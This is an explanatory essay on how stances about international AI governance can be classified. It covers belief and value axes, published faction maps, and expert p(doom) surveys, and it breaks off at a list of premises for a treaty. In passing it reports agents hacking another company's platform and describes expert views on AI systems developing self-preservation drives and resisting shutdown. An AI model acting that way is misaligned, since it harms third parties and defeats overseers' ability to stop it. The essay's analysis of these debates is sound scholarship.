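# Dimensions for classifying stances on international AI governance

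## What a stance is and what it means to place it on an axis

International AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, standards, institutions and informal norms that people use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. The subject is international partly because so few countries build the technology. *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 top AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and many of their governments cannot evaluate the most advanced systems themselves.

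A stance is the combined beliefs, values and policy preferences that a person, firm or government holds about governing AI across borders. Journalists and partisans usually sort stances along a single spectrum from "doomer" to "accelerationist". "Doomer", often a hostile label, means someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. An accelerationist thinks that AI development should go faster and that most restraints on it do harm.

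The trouble with the line is that it can put two people who want conflicting policies in the same place. Anna and Ben, two imaginary advisers to the same government, both think that, on the present course, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) will probably escape human control and kill a large part of humanity. Anna wants her government to negotiate a treaty that caps the size of new systems everywhere and sends foreign inspectors into data centres, including her own country's. Ben wants the government to refuse any such treaty, keep advanced chips away from its rivals and build the systems first, so that the most careful side has them and can take its time. Both are doomers by the usual definition, but in a treaty negotiation they would oppose each other on nearly every article.

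### Beliefs, values and preferences

Anna and Ben disagree partly because they make different forecasts. Anna thinks rival governments fear the disaster too, and that inspectors could catch a cheat. Ben thinks the rivals would sign an agreement and then cheat. They differ in feasibility belief, an actor's estimate of whether rival countries would reach an agreement on AI, keep it, and be able to check compliance. Good evidence about inspection ought to bring their views closer.

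But suppose Ben sees the evidence, accepts that inspection would work, and still says no. He holds that foreign officials have no business in his country's laboratories and that a government's first duty is to its own citizens. He and Anna now differ over values, namely whose interests count and which authority is legitimate, and no trial of inspection methods will settle that. Their policy preferences (which rules, made by whom, at what level) depend on both beliefs and values. People can therefore hold the same preference for different reasons, and an argument that persuades one opponent of a treaty may not persuade another.

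Beliefs cover more than danger and feasibility. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the research literature, sorts the disputed questions of fact into those about technology (how soon very capable systems will arrive, how they might do harm, how hard it is to make them behave as intended), deployment (who will build such systems and how they will use them) and governance (how, when and why an intervention is likely to work). According to the review, differing views on these questions underlie differing approaches to policy. Anna and Ben agree about the technology but disagree about governance, and perhaps about deployment too, since Ben's plan makes sense only if his own side can build very capable systems first.

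Conversely, people with different beliefs and values can still want much the same rules. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a long quarrel between two research communities that it calls Ethics and Alignment. The stereotypical Alignment researcher worries about extinction through a system that nobody can control, while the stereotypical Ethics researcher worries about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. A basic source of the quarrel is a difference in belief. Alignment researchers generally expect that uncontrollable agents will one day be possible, while Ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues also see a difference in values that is independent of these estimates. Alignment work expresses a mainly utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including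 future generations, whereas Ethics work gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both communities see a need for robust regulation and support many of the same proposals.

That account is based on what the two sides have written about each other. It does not show how many researchers fit either description, and Bristow and colleagues themselves treat both as caricatures. Still, it is enough to rule out the common inference that someone who supports a given AI regulation must fear extinction.

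Preferences have parts of their own, and a survey experiment has pulled some of them apart. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in three features:

- the objective, meaning whether the rules put innovation or safety first;
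- the mode of governance, meaning whether public authorities or private firms write the rules;
- the level of governance, meaning whether the rules are national or international.

Because respondents chose between whole packages, in what is called a conjoint experiment, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred public to private authority and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large.

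Different attitudes went with different features of the proposals. Respondents who saw AI as risky leaned further towards safety. Those who favour solving global problems together, even if it means giving up some national sovereignty, leaned further towards international rules. The belief about danger was related to what people wanted the rules to do, while the value was related to where they wanted them made, which is roughly the split between Anna and Ben. Lundgren and Tallberg could vary the proposals but not their respondents' attitudes, so this second set of results shows a correlation and does not prove that fear of AI produces the preference for safety.

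### Axes, camps, typologies and the single spectrum

An axis, or dimension, is a question by which actors can be ordered, and an actor's answer to it does not follow from their answers on the other axes. Two examples are "How likely is a large-scale AI disaster?" and "Would rival countries keep an agreement?" Anna and Ben give the same answer about disaster but opposite answers about agreements, so the disaster question alone would not distinguish them.

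Each axis is a question on which actors take positions. A camp is a set of actors whom an observer groups because their positions on several axes tend to occur together. This distinction matters in practice because camps form and dissolve much faster than questions do. Besides Ethics and Alignment, Bristow and colleagues already listed "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), "d/acc" (which wants to speed up defensive technology), AI security professionals, the open-source community, libertarians, venture capitalists and several more. Camps also have features that no axis captures, such as shared training and vocabulary, and people can belong to a camp because they like its members while disagreeing with half of its programme.

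A typology is a set of types that an analyst defines, often by dividing each of several axes in two and naming the combinations. Two axes give four types, three give eight, and seven give 128. An analyst can define the type "expects disaster, trusts firms to regulate themselves, wants international rules" even if nobody holds that combination of views, whereas a camp exists only if real actors hold similar positions. Several people have published maps of the AI debate, and for each map it matters whether the regions are types or camps.

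Placing stances on a single spectrum assumes that all of an actor's answers move together, so that its view of the danger would be enough to predict its views on treaties, private firms and everything else. This is a strong empirical claim, although it can look like common sense when only two actors are compared, because a line fits any two points. Lundgren and Tallberg characterise the European Union's approach as precaution, public authority and international cooperation, and that of the United States as innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility. They describe China as combining rapid innovation with state direction. That puts China nearer the United States on the objective of the rules and nearer the European Union on who should write them.

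### What earns an axis its place

People disagree about AI in dozens of ways, and listing every disagreement would not help classify stances. A question should be an axis if actors answer it differently, if their answers affect what they support, and if those answers can't already be predicted from their positions on the other axes.

Each condition excludes some questions. "Should AI benefit humanity?" fails because hardly anyone says no. Bristow and colleagues include whether "intelligence" can be quantified in their list of fundamental disagreements, but it is hard to name a treaty clause that depends on the answer. Their list also includes whether AI systems will soon do most economically useful work. That question matters a good deal for policy, but answers to it may overlap so heavily with views about danger that they add little information.

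The last condition is a matter of degree, because one answer can predict another weakly or strongly. If 60 per cent of those who expect a disaster want international rules, and 50 per cent of everyone else do, the two answers are related, but knowing one barely improves a guess at the other, and both questions are worth asking. If the figures are 95 and 5 per cent, one question is enough for nearly all purposes. Real data tend to be messier. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with the rest. This elite favoured safety less strongly and government authority more strongly, and did not differ on whether rules should be national or international. If caution, public authority and international rules made up one end of a single axis, a group could not be closer to that end on one question and further from it on another.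 The comparison was exploratory and concerns group averages, so it only hints that the questions are independent.

Axes that are independent now can also become correlated. Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for the process in which people's opinions come to fall into mutually exclusive groups. If sorting goes far enough, a person's position on one axis predicts their position on another, and the two axes become one in practice. Bristow and colleagues worry that this could happen with AI, though in 2024 they could still point to people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and to others on both sides who did not. Any list of axes therefore holds for a particular period and set of actors.

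Seven candidates recur in the disputes over international policy.

- Perceived catastrophic risk is how likely and how severe an actor believes a large-scale AI disaster to be.
- Feasibility of cooperation is the question that divides Anna and Ben, whether rivals would reach, keep and be able to check an agreement.
- Trust in states or markets concerns the mode of governance, and so whether public authorities or private firms should write the rules.
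- Locus of control asks who should hold and direct frontier AI: many firms, a few, a government, an international body, or users at large.
- Openness is about whether developers should release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
- Sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority over its own rules, divides actors by how much of that authority they would pool with other countries or give up.
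- Left-right ideology and populism (politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite) raise the question of whether the ordinary divisions of domestic politics carry over to AI.

Left-right orientation is the least secure of these. It made no difference to which proposals Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred, or to whether they wanted AI regulated at all. Among ordinary citizens, it may therefore fail the condition that a difference must change what people support. It could still matter for parties and governments, since they have donors, coalitions and rivals to consider.

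### The institutions that the disputes are about

Much of the argument concerns a few institutions. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some practices and sets duties for others according to risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. These rules include extra duties for the most advanced models over dangers such as loss of control. The Union has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

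The AI summits are a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Each host sets the agenda, and the secretariat is ad hoc. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) regard these informal arrangements as a limit on the summits' long-term effect.

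The UN General Assembly created two bodies, both confined to non-military AI, in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

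That phrase writes the distinction between beliefs and preferences into law, so the panel may say how things stand but not what governments should do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations for fear of politicising the evidence. The National, however, reported that the panel urged governments in its preliminary report to strengthen international cooperation. That advice is mild, but it assumes that cooperation can work and that common action is legitimate, and Ben accepts neither assumption.

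## Published maps of the AI policy debate

Since 2023, journalists, researchers and campaigners have published many maps of the AI debate, in different forms. The simplest use a single line from slow to fast. Most describe factions, and a few only list the questions on which people differ, leaving readers to place themselves. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues knew of no attempt to map the whole range of views. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project begun ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, cites as its rationale the lack of any public resource showing where the actors stand on the main issues.

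### Maps with one line

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. In response, The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* mapped the people driving the debate. The version that Business Standard reprinted groups executives under "slow down", "shifted", "in the middle" or "speed up", and politicians under "regulate" or "don't regulate".

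Pace and regulation are different questions. An executive can want firms to agree among themselves to slow down, and a senator can want companies to be liable for damage without having any view about pace. The "regulate" column also includes both Bernie Sanders, who proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than people in every domain), and John Thune, who wants a "light touch". "Shifted" describes how an executive's position has changed, but not what it is now. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, are both listed as "shifted", although each had just endorsed Amodei's call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it too, but he is in the middle. Each entry has a short biography, but no rule is given for the placements.

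The same month, The Standard of Hong Kong carried a similar guide from the news agency AFP. It places doomers at one end, accelerationists at the other and a cautious group in the middle. The doomers include Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle, mostly because large corporations want to avoid being on the losing side of a political fight. AFP therefore defines the two ends by what people believe about AI but the middle by corporate caution, so a company whose leaders privately expected AI to cause a catastrophe could still be in the middle.

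Choosing a different dividing line doesn't obviously help. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) proposes populism versus institutionalism as a better way to divide the American AI debate. It then describes a presidential order on AI that doesn't fit that division, because the leader of a populist movement sided with economic elites against consumer protections.

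### Maps of factions

Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023) identified at least three extremes: people trying to ward off doomsday; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, who criticized the technology companies and took a firmly negative stance. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, divides the debate differently, into doomsayers who fear extinction, reformers who concentrate on harm already happening, such as racist policing and traumatic, badly paid contract work, and warriors who talk about national security and a race with China.

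A single line cannot represent three camps if each is sometimes alone in its answer to a yes-or-no question. Such a question divides the line at one point, so it can separate either end camp from the other two, but never the middle one. Among doomers, accelerationists and critics of present harm, only accelerationists say AI companies don't need binding rules, only doomers say the risk of extinction should be a policy priority, and only critics of present harm doubt that AI will match human abilities within a few years. Whichever camp is placed in the middle, one of these answers contradicts the order.

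A map with a single axis for danger would place the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell together, although their reasoning differs. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, both argued against the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, which Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended. LeCun thought the dangers were engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell thought an existential threat was remote and worried more about disinformation and lost jobs.

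The argument depends on each camp being fairly uniform, which is only roughly true. LeCun is usually counted among the optimists but doubts that today's language models lead to human-level AI. A triangle also has no obvious corner for people who fear a disaster but build the technology anyway, including the heads of several leading laboratories. People who fear extinction want anything from more research to a complete shutdown. If the remaining corner is for everyone who worries mainly about powerful humans, it includes both critics of Silicon Valley and people worried about China.

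Later guides include more factions, so they need a rule for what counts as one. Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives the clearest rule. Members of a tribe must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core assumptions about it, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or online forums. Justen then recounts each group's history, which shows changes that a description of current views would miss. For example, in 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, but he now wants development to stop.

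Justen's rule excludes some well-known positions, including "AI as normal technology", the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton that AI is transformative in the way electricity was and should not be treated as an impending superintelligence. Justen leaves it out because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide from the American broadcaster NPR, includes it as a faction. Both choices are defensible because Justen counts communities and NPR counts outlooks, but a reader comparing the two lists could easily think a new movement had formed in the time between them.

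He also excludes China hawks. He argues that nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, and that they use the phrase to promote contradictory policies. AI safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while the "tech right" (investors and officials who favour fast, lightly regulated development) would sell chips liberally so that other countries depend on American technology. This is a sensible reason to leave the hawks out of a guide to communities, but it is a real loss for classifying stances on international governance, where how to treat a rival state is one of the main disputes. Schneier and Sanders had given that question a third of their map.

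NPR's guide does not clearly separate two of its factions. It says that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, generally fund work on AI safety, whereas "safetyists" do the research and campaign in public. Yudkowsky does research and campaigns in public, yet the guide lists him with the effective altruists. Justen puts him in a separate tradition that has a long and sometimes bitter quarrel with the movement's main funder. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an early guide from the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, had already warned that the groups were fluid and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions.

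Kate Gage's guide *The AI factions* (Higher Ground Institute, 2026) names six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. In an earlier edition, Gage explains that every faction is defined by its answer to "what is AI?" except the AI Populists, who are defined by their answer to "who has power?" AI Populists are mostly open to the technology but object to the oligarchs who own it.

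The guide's six factions can overlap. Someone who believes both that AI might kill everyone and that a few billionaires control it, as Sanders seems to, belongs to two of them. The guide's account of campaign money, updated in November 2026, shows why distinguishing between them is still useful. A tracker of political spending sorts groups that fund campaigns into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", but Gage points out that the second label covers both AI Safety donors and AI Populists, who have different aims.

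In one case the groups came out of data. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took about 740 leading accounts on Twitter (now X) and collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each, some 400,000 in all. An AI model summarised each account's views, and the summaries became the basis for clustering. Five main groups resulted:

- the "pragmatic safety establishment";
- the "high p(doom)ers", who give a high probability of catastrophe;
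- the "frontier capability maximizers";
- the "open source democratizers";
- the "paradigm skeptics".

The procedure can be repeated, unlike those behind most of these maps. But the clusters depend on who posts a lot on one platform and on which points a model included in its summaries. No group's name refers to religious or nationalist opposition to AI, although Justen, NPR and Gage all treat that as a faction.

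### Maps with explicit axes

Bristow and colleagues reprint several attempts to describe the debate as more than two camps, along with a list of axes adapted from a social media post by Emma Bluemke. Their own list of disagreements includes whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, how far people can still steer the technology, and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. They say that answers may correlate with the divide between Ethics and Alignment, but that many people hold combinations of views that neither stereotype describes. They cite examples but withhold some references to protect the individuals concerned, so readers can't check all of the evidence.

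The designer Steph Ango proposes five axes and places nobody on them:

- whether AI is on balance bad or good for humanity;
- whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) is close or far off;
- whether the "takeoff" will be slow, or so fast that AI improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months;
- whether AI should be centralised under strict controls or decentralised and accessible to everyone;
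- whether AI should serve humanity (anthropocentric), is a part of nature that will succeed us (biocentric), or is the creation of a new god (theocentric).

Some of these work better than others as axes. The slow end of "takeoff" includes the possibility that AGI never arrives, so it overlaps with the far end of the previous axis, on how soon AGI will arrive. The last axis has three positions with no obvious order. The fourth combines how strictly AI is regulated with how many people may use it, but a government could regulate AI tightly and still let everyone use it, as governments do with cars. The fourth axis also leaves out who would do the controlling. As a result, the two imaginary advisers, Anna and Ben, could agree on all five axes even if Anna were drafting a treaty that Ben wanted to stop. Both could say that AI is bad on its present course, that AGI is close, that takeoff will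 be fast, that control should be strict and that AI should serve humanity.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, start from a distinction that others took for granted. Researchers on the social effects of AI often divided their field into near-term and long-term work. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the division runs together four separate choices:

- capabilities, meaning whether to study existing systems or much more advanced ones;
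- impacts, meaning whether to look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future;
- certainty, meaning whether to stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones;
- extremity, meaning whether to consider harms of every size or to put the largest first.

Separating the four choices is useful for mixed cases. For example, a researcher might ask whether today's recommendation algorithms will weaken democratic institutions over fifty years. The systems already exist, but the effect is distant, the evidence is uncertain and the harm could be very large. Labelling this question near-term or long-term would leave out most of these details. The four choices concern research priorities rather than what anyone wants governments to do, but they separate several beliefs that arguments about AI policy tend to combine.

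The four dimensions have aligned less closely since 2020. Loss of control over AI agents was then a standard long-term topic, concerning systems that nobody had built. By September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio, OpenAI had disclosed that swarms of its own agents had worked together to hack another company's platform. The worry now concerns existing systems and present effects, though its extreme version is as speculative as before. Bristow and colleagues had objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" on similar grounds in 2024, arguing that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and that failures of control might do significant harm within ten years.

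### Three manifestos on four dimensions

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the factions. It studies "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. It examines one text for each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents those who fear extinction. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationism, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholarship on AI's present harms.

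The comparison applies the same questions to each text, under four headings. The first is the vision of the future. MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants the world to be able to halt AI development. Andreessen believes more technology can solve every material problem. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and considers refusing to build something a legitimate outcome. The second heading is social order and values. Andreessen trusts markets and the people who build things, DAIR trusts communities and insists on paying them for their part in research, and MIRI complains that laboratories are not taking the problem seriously.

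The other two headings concern the role of science and the amount of human agency. MIRI holds that science could escape human control once AI does the research. Andreessen holds that science drives moral as well as material progress, while DAIR denies that it is ever politically neutral. On agency, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts present the future as already determined unless people adopt the remedy each proposes, which is global control for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and organising from below for DAIR.

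That finding depends on a broad definition of determinism. "There will be a catastrophe unless governments act" is a conditional forecast, and someone who makes it presumably thinks governments can act. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention and that DAIR explicitly rejects determinism, yet they count both as deterministic. A more cautious reading is that all three texts present very few ways to avoid the future they describe.

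The study's design limits what the comparison can show about dimensions. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the groups for their distinct assessments of risk, so the texts' disagreement about AI's future is unsurprising. With one text per group, every dimension also separates the same three items, so the comparison can't show whether a person could share both Andreessen's faith in markets and MIRI's fear of extinction. Genre may also explain some of the contrast, since DAIR's text is about how to conduct research, while the others are a manifesto and a warning. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the study a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy, including political views and geography, to later work.

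Their short survey of national policies suggests that later work would have much to add. They find the American government moving towards accelerationist language, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute combining concerns from the other two groups. They describe Brazil, Russia and China in terms found in none of the three manifestos: economic modernisation, independence from Western platforms, and centrally planned industrial development.

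### The same people on five maps

A simple test is to place five well-known people: Amodei, Musk, LeCun, Timnit Gebru and Steve Bannon. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bannon is a former strategist for Donald Trump who wants to slow AI development. A dash means that no clear placement is on record.

| | The New York Times | AFP in The Standard | Schneier on Security (2023) | Justen | Texas Public Radio |
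|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down | Doomer | – | AI safety, through his company | Effective altruist |
| Musk | Shifted | Mentioned with the doomers, not classed | Doomsayer | – | – |
| LeCun | – | Accelerationist | – | – | – |
| Gebru | – | – | Reformer | Ethics and bias | AI ethics |
| Bannon | – | – | – | MAGA base | Populist right |

Neither of the maps with a single line includes Gebru or Bannon. It isn't clear where either would go, since Gebru wants companies held to account but isn't persuaded by extinction scenarios, and Bannon's objections include jobs, child safety and religion. Justen and NPR include both, and their labels nearly match.

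Amodei's four labels don't contradict one another because they describe different things: a policy he supports, a belief about danger, a community and a philosophical movement. AFP calls LeCun an accelerationist because he dismissed warnings of extinction, but that is a belief about risk and doesn't by itself commit him to any pace of AI development. Musk's two clear placements are three years apart, so they may reflect a change in his views as much as a difference between the maps.

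### What the mapmakers leave out

These maps are rough, but that is defensible given their modest aims. Justen's guide began as a talk for journalists new to AI. He warns that knowing someone's tribe doesn't reveal their exact beliefs, and he asks readers not to join a tribe. Ango claims only that the five axes help to reveal a person's hopes and fears.

The best support for the defence is probably a glossary in Gage's earlier edition. It lists several meanings of "safety", including preventing extinction, preventing discrimination and protecting children. On the tech right, the word can also mean a disguised attempt by big firms to get rules that suit them. Newcomers who don't know this will misread much of what people say. This range of meanings is a problem for Schneier and Sanders, who had tried to tell the camps apart by the different words they tend to use.

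A rough map does more harm when readers mistake it for a measurement, and few of the mapmakers explain how they assigned people to groups. The New York Times and AFP describe groups without giving criteria. Justen gives criteria for what counts as a tribe but not for who belongs to one. Schneier and Sanders classify people by vocabulary but give no procedure for doing so. Oldenburg and Papyshev explain their choice of texts, *AI discourse analyzed* explains its clustering, and Gage's guide has a section on method and invites corrections. Several mapmakers also have a stake in the debate. Justen discloses that his employer gets money from a major funder of AI safety work, and Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers.

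Most of the maps are also about American domestic politics. Nearly everyone The New York Times places is an American executive or politician. Justen ends by discussing the White House, Gage covers the midterms, and NPR mostly covers American factions. Even the three manifestos in Oldenburg and Papyshev's study come from American authors or organisations. The exceptions are mainly lists of questions, such as Ango's, which mention no country because they mention no actors. A European official or an Indian minister would be hard to place on any of the faction maps.

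None of the maps uses the level of governance, national or international, to sort stances. They mention proposals for international action, such as Amodei's call for a global slowdown and MIRI's call for worldwide controls, but only as details about someone already classified on other grounds. NPR's guide comes closest. It reports that Sanders and Bannon both demanded restrictions on AI at a conference in September 2026, but that Sanders wanted a treaty with China while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

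## Perceived catastrophic risk, and why it does not settle views on international rules

The single spectrum depends mostly on perceived catastrophic risk, which people often state as one number, their "p(doom)" (probability of doom).

These numbers are hard to compare because they were produced in different ways. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists estimates of the risk of human extinction from three current or former researchers at leading laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median forecast of a group of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise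 their answers.

| Who | Event | By when | Assuming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Nothing stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70%, as reported |
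| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 10% |
| Panel average, Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable social damage, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | No additional measures against AI risks | 21.5% |

The events differ greatly in severity. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, while the death of a tenth of the people alive would mean about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that even the examples in their top category may differ in severity, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

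Timing changes the meaning of a probability too. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, but over a century it is about 0.1 per cent a year. A government that expects the disaster within three years has to ask whether anyone could negotiate and ratify a treaty in time, whereas one that expects it in 2090 could start by building institutions. Expectations about timing also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median year by which AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

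Williams's 70 per cent estimate is conditional on nobody regulating or slowing down. Someone with the same view of the technology who expected governments to act would give a lower figure, so an unconditional p(doom) depends partly on what a person expects governments to do. To place people on this axis, it is better to ask what they expect if nobody adopts new rules, because otherwise someone who is optimistic about treaties may be mistaken for someone who is optimistic about AI.

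Views on international rules also depend on which disaster people fear. Some fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can't stop them. Others fear misuse, such as a small group building a biological weapon with an AI system that works as designed. Still others fear that a government or company will use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. If any careless developer could lose control of a system, that is a reason to limit development everywhere. Preventing misuse might require restricting access to dangerous systems, which the few countries that build them could arrange among themselves. Someone who fears concentrated power may see a central authority over AI as part of the danger.

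Saeri and colleagues found that the experts gave each of five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and firms took practical precautions. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. An expert can therefore think a catastrophe quite likely without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

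Averages can also hide differences within a group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median probability they gave to extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. Responses also differ between groups. In 2023, 70 per cent of American voters in a national poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

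### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements on a five-point scale and found that their answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

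The clusters are correlations between opinions, so they don't show how many respondents held all the opinions in either one. Many must have held some from both. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless the two questions had very different respondents, at least a fifth agreed with both. These answers are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but they make "believes in AI risk" a poor yes-or-no category.

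Respondents also said when people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible". Their answers were closely related to their beliefs about control. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who said it should never be built gave 1.8.

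Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know least about AI safety research. Some 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing the term correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also had each respondent read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed.

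The sample is also a problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 per cent responded, so those already interested in AI safety may be overrepresented. Even so, only 9.3 per cent of respondents, about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire. The results are decent evidence that certain beliefs tend to occur together, but not of how common those beliefs are in the profession. None of the nine statements mentions governments or treaties, either. "We should never build AGI" is a view about speed, and people who agree on it could still disagree about who should enforce it.

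Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar division by a different method. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into conclusions and premises. They then used the models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identify the root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any other. In the average pair, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values.

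Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects very capable systems to arrive gradually, with many well-behaved AIs to guard against the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final. Koçak and colleagues see the main division in the whole debate as between design and emergence. Optimists think engineers can leave dangerous drives out, while pessimists think capabilities and failures will exceed anyone's foresight.

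Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people may argue in public from premises that did not persuade them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the summaries are mostly accurate but doesn't solve either problem. If the finding holds, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute over danger.

### From danger to a treaty

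Suppose the evidence did come in and everyone agreed that the danger was large. They would have a case for binding international rules only if they also accepted several other premises:

1. On the present course, the risk of a large-scale disaster is high.
2. Restraint by one country would not be enough to prevent it.
3. Rules made by governments would reduce it.
4. Rival countries can reach an agreement and check that the others keep it.
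5. The authority that results would not be worse than the danger.
6. The benefits lost through delay are worth giving up.

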